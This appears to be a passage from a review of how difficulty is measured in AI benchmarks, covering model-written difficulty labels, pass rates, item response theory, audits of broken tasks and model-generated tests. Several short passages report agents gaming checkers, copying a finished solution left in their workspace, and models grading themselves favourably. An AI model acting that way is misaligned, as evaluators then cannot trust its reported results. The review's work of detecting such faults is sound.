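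All these tests compare ratings with difficulty for people, whereas a developer choosing training data usually wants to know what is hard for a model. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that labels made by people mainly reflect what people find hard. The gap is now large on LeetCode. *PerfArena* (2026) tested 13 recent models on 33 problems at each level, in seven programming languages:

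| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 94% | 73% |

Eleven of the 13 models solved at least 90% of the problems at every difficulty level. If GPT-6 Astra called a LeetCode Hard problem easy, that label would be accurate for the model but not for programmers. Asking about each group separately can help prevent this confusion. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rated every task once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. But confusion about whose difficulty to rate can't fully explain the low ratings, because the LeetCode and medical prompts both specified this.

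### Difficulty in a model's activations

A model might carry information about difficulty that does not come out in its ratings. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for it in the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They gave 60 models a set of problems and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Then they fitted a linear probe, which predicts difficulty as a weighted sum:

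predicted difficulty = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and position, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from fitting the formula to problems of known difficulty. The team used 500 problems from each mathematics set, fitted the probe to 80% of them and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until every problem had been in a test group.

The best probes of model activations had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and 0.81 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Those difficulty scores came from how well people did. On GSM8K, where the scores came from how often language models succeeded, the best correlation was 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty derived from other models' results. Their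 experiment didn't test whether activations match the difficulty labels that models write.

The comparison is also confounded because the human and model scores are for different problems. The GSM8K problems may be too alike in difficulty for a probe to rank them well. A cleaner test would use human and model scores for the same problems.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. On the AMC problems, even a model with half a billion parameters gave a correlation of 0.82. A model that small presumably solves few of these problems, so its activations are unlikely to reflect a sound estimate of its chances of solving them. The probe may be detecting something simpler, such as the topic, which would predict difficulty well in a competition where harder problems tend to use more advanced mathematics.

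The result gives only limited reason to trust a dataset's labels, because a model can contain useful information about difficulty and still give a bad rating when asked. To extract that information, a developer needs access to the activations and a set of problems whose difficulty someone has already measured.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems with numbered difficulty levels. The probe carried over to other problems to some extent, correctly giving lower scores to GSM8K problems. They also had several models attempt the DeepMath problems, and accuracy fell as the labelled difficulty rose, so the labels do predict failure, at least on average. The paper describes the labels as manual annotations. If that is right, they show what careful grading can achieve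 but are weak evidence of how accurate models' ratings are.

### Labels tied to how a task is built

Model-assigned labels have also predicted failure when a developer first set out what would make a task harder. For *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 2,910 short tasks for agents that operate web pages, such as setting a slider or filtering a table. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the specifications and assigned the difficulty labels at the same time. It was instructed to use default settings and simple pages for easy tasks, and to make other tasks harder through realistic features such as clutter, tight spacing, several similar controls or nested menus, without tricks such as invisible elements.

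The average pass rate across six models and four ways of operating the page fell from 87.3% in the easiest of four tiers to 65.2% in the hardest. Broken tasks are unlikely to explain the drop, because a person had carried out every task twice and the team had corrected the broken ones.

GPT-5.2 Pro also scored each task on seven aspects of difficulty, some of which tracked failure more closely than others. The score for how precise an action had to be correlated with failure at 0.44, while the score for how hard it was to tell the right control from similar ones correlated at only 0.09. The gap in pass rate between tiers also varied by agent. From the easiest tier to the hardest, the pass rate fell from 83.0% to 49.5% for agents that worked from screenshots alone, but only from 92.8% to 80.4% for those with a richer set of browser tools. Difficulty for agents did not match difficulty for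 people. Resizing table columns took a person fewer than two steps on average, yet agents succeeded only 24.4% of the time.

In ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks, difficulty comes from a program's settings. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) wrote each type of task as a set of variables, rules and a goal, such as spending as little as possible. They then sampled the settings, and a solver either found a provably best plan or rejected the task. The instructions, starting data and checker all came from the same solved problem.

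One of the easy tasks has four customers who want a total of 32 sound panels, with 27 in stock. The agent has to buy the rest from vendors with different prices, delivery times and minimum orders, and meet each customer's deadline. One type of hard task has 20 to 32 customers and adds factory lines that build several parts in parallel.

The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in five attempts fell sharply between easy and hard:

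| Agents work through | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 70.5% | 22.3% |
| Browser tools | 46.5% | 7.7% |
| Screenshots and mouse | 56.0% | 9.5% |

Part of the reason is that the checker runs more checks on hard tasks, about 123 on average compared with 56 on easy ones, and an agent that breaks any explicit constraint fails. If an agent passed each check independently 99.5% of the time, it would pass all 56 about 75% of the time and all 123 about 54% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, but the example shows how adding requirements can make a task harder even if no single requirement is harder.

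The numbers of factory workstations, manufacturing orders and vendors were among the settings that best predicted failure. The depth of a product's parts list and the ratio of stock to demand had almost no relation to failure, because the generator hardly varied them between levels. Rana and Ivanov could find this out because they ran the agents and compared the results with the settings.

In both benchmarks, the developers decided in advance what a harder task would contain, varied it across similar tasks, and reported how often agents failed. With a free rating, by contrast, the rater usually compares unrelated tasks on a scale that nobody has tied to particular features, and the developer publishes the rating without checking it against anyone's attempts.

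Developers can also build measured results into the label itself. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *LeanCat*, graded 100 theorems from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, that models had to prove in the proof checker Lean. Half of each grade was the opinion of two mathematicians. The other half came from attempts by five models:

difficulty = max(0, 10 − 2*P* − 0.5*S*)

*P* is the number of models that proved the theorem, and *S* is the number that stated it correctly in Lean but failed to prove it. If three models prove a theorem and one only states it, the score is 10 − 6 − 0.5 = 3.5. The best model later solved 55% of the "easy" theorems and none of the "high" ones in up to four attempts. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the labels, but the same five models had helped set the labels, so the agreement is partly circular. A model that had no part in the grading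 would give a better test.

The LeanCat team chose the cut-off scores so that exactly 20 theorems would be easy, 40 medium and 40 high. ComponentBench aimed for ten easy, ten medium and ten hard tasks for each type of control, and An and Wang asked for two of each in every set. In all three cases, a chart of the labels would mainly show the developers' quotas. Such charts are also not comparable across datasets, because agents solved 65.2% of the tasks in ComponentBench's hardest tier in a single attempt, while coding agents solved only 22.3% of ERP-Bench's hard tasks in five attempts.

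## Does measuring difficulty by pass rate solve the problem?

A pass rate is better than a difficulty label because it records the results of actual attempts at the task. If a developer reports that a named model solved a task in three of ten attempts, other developers can check this by running the same model, which they can't do with the label "hard". Pass rates from different datasets can also be compared if the same model made the attempts under the same conditions.

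A pass rate depends on the solver as much as on the task, and it is noisy unless the model makes many attempts. A low pass rate also doesn't distinguish a task that is too hard for the model from one that nobody could pass because the answer key is wrong.

### Separating the task from the solver

As the PerfArena results showed, the same LeetCode problems can have quite different pass rates for different models. Item response theory, which comes from the design of school and university exams, tries to separate the solver's influence from the task's. In the version that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes, each response depends on the solver's ability and on the task's difficulty and discrimination. The usual formula is:

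*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

*P* is the chance that the solver gets the task right. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the chance rises as ability increases. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every task the same *a*. A program fits this model by searching for the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which solvers solved which tasks.

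Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 35 language models on 2,000 questions from DeepMath, the mathematics collection with numbered difficulty levels. The table below takes four of their ability estimates and uses the formula, with *a* = 1, to work out each model's chance on two questions of different difficulty:

| Model | Share of the 2,000 solved | Ability | Chance at difficulty −2 | Chance at difficulty 0.6 |
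|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13% | −3.43 | 19% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | −2.17 | 46% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.14 | 87% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 95% | 2.81 | 99% | 90% |

A dataset card could correctly list the second question's pass rate as 2% or as 90%. The method is attractive because the question's difficulty on the fitted scale is 0.6 in either case.

The method assumes that all solvers find roughly the same questions hard, and the result still depends on which solvers are in the table. It also adds less than its users sometimes suppose. Li and colleagues illustrate its advantage with two questions that 13 of the 35 models each solved, but whose fitted difficulties were 0.599 and 0.778. They attribute the gap to four fairly able models that solved the first question but not the second. That can't produce a gap in the Rasch model, because when every solver attempts every question,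 the estimated difficulty of a question depends only on how many solvers got it right, not which ones. The gap probably comes from the 400 simulated solvers they added to the table.

Item response theory is more useful when different solvers attempt different tasks. A task that only weak agents have tried will have a low pass rate, and fitting the model can correct for their weakness. A version that estimates the discrimination parameter *a* separately for each task can also account for which solvers succeeded.

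Neither version is a good measure of how difficult a question is for people. In Li and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between a question's error rate across the 35 models and its human-rated difficulty was 0.34, and the fitted difficulties correlated no better with the ratings. Part of the mismatch may come from the ratings themselves. They follow a scale for competition mathematics, and Li and colleagues mention that language models can assign levels on that scale automatically. If a model rated the DeepMath questions, the 0.34 is a correlation between error rates and another model's ratings, rather than human ones.

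For agents, the solver includes the software that passes the model's commands to the computer. In *TERMINALWORLD*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 200 command-line tasks through four such programs, and its pass rate ranged from 45.0% to 62.5%. Some of the spread came from runs that crashed before the agent could start. Without those runs, the range was 57.3% to 64.8%. A pass rate is therefore incomplete if it is reported with the model but not the software.

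### How many attempts are enough?

If a task's true pass rate is *p* and a model makes *n* independent attempts, the measured rate will typically miss the true one by about one standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model attempts a task four times and its true pass rate is 0.5, the standard error of the measured pass rate is √(0.25 / 4) = 0.25. The model will get exactly two of the four right only 37.5% of the time. With 64 attempts, the standard error falls to about 0.06.

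The formula misleads when a model never succeeds, because putting *p* = 0 into it gives a standard error of zero. A better question is how high the true rate could be without making a run of failures very surprising. The last column gives the rate at which the chance of no successes is 5%:

| Attempts | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 53% |
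| 18 | 0.12 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 5% |

A model that solves a task half the time can still fail it four times in a row, so a developer who sees four failures in four runs may be wrong to call the task unsolved.

Selecting tasks by pass rate makes this worse. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, each with a true pass rate of 0.5, tries each one four times and keeps those with no successes. About 62 tasks will qualify and be published with a pass rate of zero, but the model would solve them about half the time on new attempts. A developer who selects tasks this way should therefore measure the pass rate again on new attempts before publishing it.

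### Harbor-Index

Terminal-Bench, a project that tests agents on command-line work, had to deal with both noise and broken tasks when it built a small, difficult benchmark from existing ones. The benchmark, *Harbor-Index*, was released in 2026 and started with 6,627 candidate tasks from 54 benchmarks, including software engineering, scientific reasoning and data analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task six times, three with their own maker's agent software and three with a shared program called Terminus-2, for a total of 18 attempts per task. The project removed tasks with more than six successes, which left 1,311.

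Some of those tasks will have got through by luck. If a task has a true pass rate of 0.5 and the attempts are independent, the chance of six or fewer successes in 18 is about 12%. At a true pass rate of 0.4, the chance is 37%.

The attempts were not independent, because each of the six combinations of model and software made three. If the 0.5 is the average success rate for these six combinations, the 12% is too high, because differences between them make the total number of successes vary less. For example, if three combinations always solve the task and three never do, the total is always nine and the task never survives. But if the 0.5 describes leading agents in general, and these six are a small sample of them, the 12% is too low. In the extreme case, each combination is equally likely to solve the task on all three attempts or on none. The task then survives if at most two combinations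 solve it, which happens 34% of the time.

Bad luck was a smaller problem than badly designed tasks. Terminal-Bench had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, inspect each of the 1,311 tasks, including its instructions, checker, reference solution and all 18 attempts. To pass, a task's checker could test only what followed from the instructions or the environment, and its difficulty had to come from reasoning, expertise or long work rather than from details such as unstated rounding rules. This audit cut the pool to 307 tasks. On a sample of 74 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdict as Gemini 89% of the time, and Gemini never accepted a task that Opus rejected.

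Fourteen human reviewers then examined the 307, and the project reports that they rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. A panel of three chose 100 of the remaining tasks for difficulty and variety. After several rounds of repairs, 82 were left. Some of the faults that the reviewers rejected or repaired were:

| Source of the task | Fault | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
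| GAIA2 | A background program never triggered the simulated events that the task relied on, so every attempt ran out of time | Too low |
| SWE-bench Pro | The checker demanded identifiers and log formats that the instructions never mentioned | Too low |
| SkillsBench | The checker compared correct answers with out-of-date spreadsheet values | Too low |
| CRUST-Bench | An agent could pass by writing in a fixed value, because the checker never tested whether the computation had run | Too high |
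| FeatureBench | The agent's own workspace held a finished copy of the feature it had to write, and stronger models copied it | Too high |

The reviewers saw only tasks that had passed the automated audit, so their figure of one third may understate how common faults were among the 1,311 tasks. If all of Gemini's rejections were correct, about 84% of the tasks that agents reliably failed were faulty. The real figure is probably lower, because Gemini was cautious and would have rejected some tasks for tedious formatting rather than faults. Even a fault rate of one third is enough to ruin a dataset built by keeping the tasks with the lowest pass rates.

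The last two rows of the table show that a high pass rate doesn't prove a task is sound either. A task can look easy because it is contaminated or because agents can cheat on it. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) cites an audit of five command-line benchmarks in which agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks by cheating.

GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software had the highest pass rate on the final 82 tasks, at 25.6%. A judging model reviewed 1,414 attempts and found nine in which the agent had gamed the checker and 39 that the checker or infrastructure had wrongly failed, so about 97% of the verdicts seem right.

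Even with sound tasks, a low pass rate can have causes other than difficulty. Terminal-Bench set most time limits at 1.2 to 1.5 times what the fastest model had needed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 ran out of time on about 11% of attempts. The open-weight models did so on 31% to 46%, partly because they took longer per step, so their pass rates reflect speed as well as skill. Terminal-Bench also put Gemini 3.1 at a disadvantage by using its failures, along with those of other models, to choose which tasks to keep.

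### Telling hard tasks from broken ones

Benchmarks other than those Terminal-Bench drew on also have faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a model-based audit of 168 benchmarks. The audit flagged major flaws in 137 of the 500 questions sampled from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, but in only 5 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Some of the flags may be false alarms, since an auditing model could wrongly flag a question that is too hard for it to interpret.

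Expert review doesn't remove every fault. ScienceAgentBench's creators and nine specialists checked its 102 data-analysis tasks over several rounds, but *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 defects that a later audit found and the creators confirmed.

Looking at which models fail takes less work than inspecting every task. On a sound task, better models should succeed more often. If weak models tend to pass and strong ones tend to fail, the answer key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives a formal version of this test. If the Rasch model holds, success on any one question should never correlate negatively with success on another or with the total score, so questions that break this rule are worth inspecting.

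Patterns in models' responses can help identify faulty questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the responses of 114 models on seven benchmarks to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had wrong or debatable answers, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, the figure was 95%.

But these methods need some models to pass and others to fail. If every model fails a task, there is no pattern to examine, and developers looking for hard material most want to keep such tasks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) audits these tasks themselves. It separates candidates for real difficulty from tasks that need repair, and leaves some unresolved until more evidence is available.

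A pass rate alone doesn't distinguish between different causes of failure. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, recommends reading the logs of failed attempts to find out whether the agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unfair. The cause may be "clerical", as when an agent puts a dollar sign in a field that should contain only a number. It may also have little to do with the task, as when GPT-5 failed because it opened files in an interactive text editor that it couldn't operate.

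### Human time and command counts

Benchmark makers can also measure difficulty by the work a task involves, such as how long a skilled person needs or how many commands a known solution contains. These figures don't depend on which models are available.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. Each task has an estimate of how long a skilled person would take, with a median of about 1.6 hours. The team counted a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 0.3 of the available marks:

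| Time for a skilled person | Share of tasks hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

The time a task takes people is clearly related to its difficulty for agents, but short tasks were often hard for them. Only 11.1% of the tasks in the first row were easy for agents (an average score above 0.7). The percentages would fit a group of just nine tasks, one of them easy, so the exact figures mean little. The mismatch can arise when an agent works from screenshots. A person can easily close a pop-up that drifts across the screen, but the agent clicks where the pop-up used to be.

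In a larger comparison, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) also found a moderate relationship between human times and difficulty for agents. Across 1,676 agent tasks, human times predicted from the tasks' fitted difficulty for agents had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the real times.

Chu and colleagues built command-line tasks from recordings that developers had shared of their own work. Each task has both a human time and a reference solution, so time and command count can be compared directly. Across eight models, tasks whose solutions needed 21 or more commands had pass rates between 25.0% and 41.2%, whatever the human time. Tasks with 6 to 10 commands had pass rates as high as 70.6%.

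Command count predicted pass rate more clearly than human time did, because human time includes waiting as well as work. Tasks with at most five commands had a pass rate of 51.0% even when the recording ran for more than three minutes, perhaps because a program was compiling. Tasks with 21 or more commands that a person finished in under a minute had a pass rate of 25.0%.

This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of human time as a measure of difficulty. According to Chu and colleagues, most of the recordings are planned demonstrations, so they leave out the time the developer spent working out what to do. If a task is hard because of the thinking it requires, the length of a recording by someone who already knows the answer won't reflect that difficulty.

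Command count can also understate difficulty, because a short solution can still be hard to find, like Lin and Chen's one-line proofs. Bercovich argues that real difficulty is conceptual and that adding more of the same work doesn't improve a task. A broken task can also have a short human completion time and a short reference solution, so neither measure replaces an audit.

### Forecasting difficulty without running the task

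Measuring pass rates for agents is expensive. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million tokens, and the large evaluation behind Harbor-Index cost more than $300,000. Krsteski and Meyer therefore tested whether a developer can forecast a task's difficulty from its description, which uses about a twenty-fifth as many tokens.

Their data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents. They fitted a Rasch model to the results to estimate each task's difficulty relative to others in the same benchmark, then tried to forecast those estimates. For the forecast, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out some reasoning about each task without attempting it in the real environment. They then ran this reasoning through smaller models to measure the entropy of each next-token prediction, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each candidate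 token. Entropy is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. The full method combined the entropy figures with other features of the task and its text.

The rank correlations with actual difficulty were:

| Forecast based on | Benchmarks included in the fitting | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| All features together | 0.40 | 0.23 |

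The length of a task's description barely predicts its difficulty. The full method does better, but its correlation of 0.23 on unseen benchmarks is too weak for labelling individual tasks. In a variant of the experiment, the method correctly ordered two tasks from the same benchmark by difficulty 68% of the time, and 60% when the benchmark was unseen, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who already has results for a benchmark could use such forecasts to decide which new tasks to test first.

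Krsteski and Meyer also show how an evaluation can make a bad forecast look good. Earlier work scored forecasts by AUC, the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a failed one. The predicted score combines the agent's ability with the task's difficulty, so a forecast can do well based on agent ability alone. Assigning every task the same difficulty gave an AUC of 0.715, and assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty gave 0.806, even though neither method distinguishes between tasks in the same benchmark.

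They also suggest using the forecasts to find tasks that turn out much harder or easier than expected. An unexpectedly hard task may be broken, and an unexpectedly easy one may be familiar from training. They cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, which found material faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that models often failed. One audited task lacked information that the agent needed, and it was 1.41 standard deviations harder than forecast. Another, which the audit discussed as a case of contamination, was 0.56 standard deviations easier. Both differences are in the expected direction. But the two tasks had the same forecast, 0.05, so the difference between them comes entirely from the agents' results and was already visible in the pass rates of 9% and 72%.

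## Are tests written by models as valid and as hard as tests written by people?

A question in a test made from a synthetic dataset is valid if it follows its specification and its answer is right. The test as a whole is valid if it ranks models the same way as a trusted test, such as a carefully checked one written by people.

A generated test with clear questions and a correct answer key can still rank models unreliably if it is so easy that all models score about 99%, because a few slips will decide the ranking. A test with some wrong answers in its key can still rank models correctly if the errors lower every model's score by about the same amount.

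### CondaQA and DROP

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement in a Wikipedia passage. For example, it asks whether a man could still use his guitar after a fire destroys nearly all of his possessions except a guitar and a car. DROP asks questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with details in a passage. Both tests also include edited passages or questions to check whether a model's answer changes when it should.

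The instructions for human question writers worked badly as prompts, so the team broke the work into steps. For CondaQA, the model identified what the passage negated and what that implied before writing a question. It wrote eight questions per passage. Further calls to the model checked them against the rules, and the team kept the first that passed.

One of the researchers then judged larger samples by hand and found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The team also asked 16 language-processing researchers to compare generated questions with the human originals. These reviewers judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The comparison covered only 63 pairs across both tests, so each gap amounts to one or two questions. The generated questions were therefore about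 as valid as the human ones.

To compare difficulty, the team kept only valid generated questions on which at least two of three paid participants had agreed about the answer. Five models took both versions. The CondaQA scores below are accuracies, and the DROP scores give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
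|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The main exception was on a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires the right answer for all four versions of a passage. Llama scored 51.2% on that measure with the human questions and 36.4% with the generated ones.

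The DROP gap probably overstates how much harder the human-written questions are, because the human sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 other questions from the original test, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. Gill and colleagues checked whether numerical answers, which get no partial credit, made the sample harder, but the generated version had even more of them. Filtering may also have widened both gaps, because the team removed ambiguous questions only from the generated versions. Reviewers had called 42% of the human CondaQA questions they saw invalid, so some of the human versions' difficulty may come from faulty questions.

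Passage length can't explain the gaps, because both versions drew on the same passages. But generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words and human ones 27, which Gill and colleagues take as a sign that people wrote less predictable questions. A longer question can contain more conditions to keep track of, so length may explain part of the CondaQA gap, but the team didn't compare questions of equal length. However, Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, found that the longest generated questions tended to be easier, probably because the extra detail helped models recall the answer.

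### Can a generated test be hard?

Gill and colleagues designed their prompts to produce valid questions, so their results don't show that models can only write easy ones. *DevBench* (2026) tests code completion with 1,800 model-written items, and the best model, GPT-5.5, passed only 43.5% of them.

In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used copies of a model to write test problems and make them harder. One copy writes a problem, such as finding the sentence that doesn't belong in a paragraph. Another checks that the problem is sound, and a third tries to solve it. If the solver succeeds, the writer has to produce a harder version, and this continues until the solver fails or the process reaches a limit on attempts. The best of twelve models averaged 60% on the resulting tests.

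Low scores alone don't show that tests written by models are good, because many of the problems may be broken, as Terminal-Bench found with its hardest candidates. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 19.5% on these tests, while the older Claude 3 Haiku averaged 53.5%. The newer model's much lower average suggests that something other than reasoning, perhaps the answer format, affected the scores.

Asking for hard questions may not work either, judging by the "hard" LeetCode problems that GPT-4o itself rated medium. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two judging models preferred problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, but they ranked overall quality, which doesn't measure how often a model would solve each problem.

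### The same ranking with different scores

An easier test can still put models in the right order. Suppose four models take a human-written test and a generated one:

| Model | Human-written test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 88% |
| D | 70% | 94% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is 0.99 because the scores rise together almost in a straight line. But the average is 55% on one test and 83% on the other, and someone who saw only the generated test would think model A was as good as model D is on the human one. Two tests can therefore have a high correlation of either kind and still differ greatly in difficulty.

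D's lead over C also shrinks from ten points to six. On an even easier test with 100 questions, the scores might be 98%, 99%, 99% and 100%, and the order would depend on one or two answers.

The DROP results follow this pattern, with all five models in the same order on both versions. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and the rank correlation was −0.3. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones even for comparing models. But the CondaQA reversal is weak evidence about ranking in general, because with about 59 generated questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, and the best and worst models were only eight points apart.

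Bommarito (2026) made a larger comparison using *SHELF*, a collection of 62,899 model-written documents for testing whether software can sort texts as a library would. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, by how well a simple classifier could identify a document's subject from those numbers. The ranking correlated at 0.87 with one based on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and at 0.77 with one based on real catalogue records. The rankings from the two human-written collections correlated more closely with each other, at 0.96.

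The scores themselves were much higher on the generated documents. A basic word-counting method scored 0.88 (out of 1) on them, but only 0.51 on the Gutenberg passages and 0.56 on the catalogue records. When Bommarito cut every document to its first 200 words to control for length, the scores were still 0.85, 0.45 and 0.55. One cause was that generated documents contained the name of their own subject about three times as often as the Gutenberg passages did. But deleting such giveaway words lowered scores by only a few points, so most of the gap has some other cause.

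### Questions grounded in documents

Majurski and Matuszek tested whether a model writes better questions when it works from a document instead of from memory. They took 100 passages from each of twelve question-answering datasets. A model read each passage, listed topics an expert should know, and wrote a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. The models taking the test saw the question without the passage, so their task was harder than that of the model that wrote it.

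The comparison test used questions that people had already written about the passages. Many made sense only next to the passage ("What day was the game played on?"), so another model reworded them and added wrong options. The "human" test was therefore partly written by a model, which may have made the two tests more alike.

The correlation between accuracy on the generated and human multiple-choice questions was 0.743 when questions from five generators were pooled. Each data point was one model's accuracy on one dataset, so part of the agreement reflects which datasets are easy for every model. When the models were ranked by their average accuracy across datasets, the correlation was 0.91. It fell to 0.61 when the models had to answer without options.

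The results depended heavily on the generator:

| Generator | Correlation in accuracy | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Phi-4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

GPT-4.1-mini wrote long questions that almost every model answered correctly. Phi-4's questions often strayed from the source. Given a passage about Queen Victoria's lonely childhood, it wrote a question about how the British Empire's educational policies had shaped the leadership qualities needed in the twenty-first century. Llama-4-Maverick did best at writing multiple-choice questions. It had also reworded the human questions, but that probably doesn't explain its success, because in a check on some of the datasets,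 the rankings from its questions agreed just as well with rankings from human questions that other models had reworded.

Majurski and Matuszek also tried to reproduce six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, from open textbooks. Models' results on the new and original questions had a correlation of 0.78 for accuracy and 0.83 for rank, even though the questions covered different topics. The researchers checked 120 questions by hand and found 111 correct. That count is slightly too high, because it includes a question that puts the renewable share of Germany's electricity in 2020 at 2.4%. The reviewers accepted the figure because it matched an incomplete table in the source.

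### Does a generated test favour the model that wrote it?

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests modelled on human ones and then take each other's. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group:

bias = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on the human test)

The average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model with average results on the mathematics test written by people would therefore score about 10% above average on one it wrote itself.

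Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Topic choice and wording style accounted for the rest. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 12 of them with wrong answers in the key, and two equally good models each get 80 of the other 88 right. If the model that wrote the key repeats nine of its mistakes and the other model makes two of the same mistakes, they score 89 and 82. Twelve wrong answers is a realistic number because a checking model rated about 88% of the generated keys correct.

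Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias to nearly zero by having the models reword each other's questions, review their answers in light of the others' answers, and pool their tests. Most of the reduction came from pooling. The average correlation with human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Bias can be larger when the model that wrote a test also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated the texts into English. When each model also graded the translations, it ranked itself first on average. Claude ranked itself 0.55 places higher than the other two models ranked it. With an independent grader, the advantage from writing the test was 0.09 places for Claude and at most 0.24 for the others. When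 the models wrote the source texts in English, there was little or no bias.

Other studies found hardly any advantage for models from the same family as the generator. *DevBench* reports no statistically significant advantage, and Yoa and colleagues found one of between −0.5 and 2 points for GPT, Gemini and Claude. But in their setup the model that wrote the problems also acted as the solver, so the test mostly kept problems that this model had failed. That would lower its score and could hide an advantage. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar test made of items that a panel of models had got wrong, shows that such selection can also lower the scores of other models in the same family. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI did better on items chosen without their own family's panel member, even when that member's own score was left out.

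### Uses of a generated test

On this evidence, a generated test is a reasonable way to compare models of clearly different ability, especially in a subject with no human-written test. In the translation study by Xu and colleagues, the three leading models mostly ranked three weaker ones the same way. A generated test can't predict a model's accuracy on human-written questions or real work, and it is a poor way to choose between two models of similar ability if one of them wrote it.

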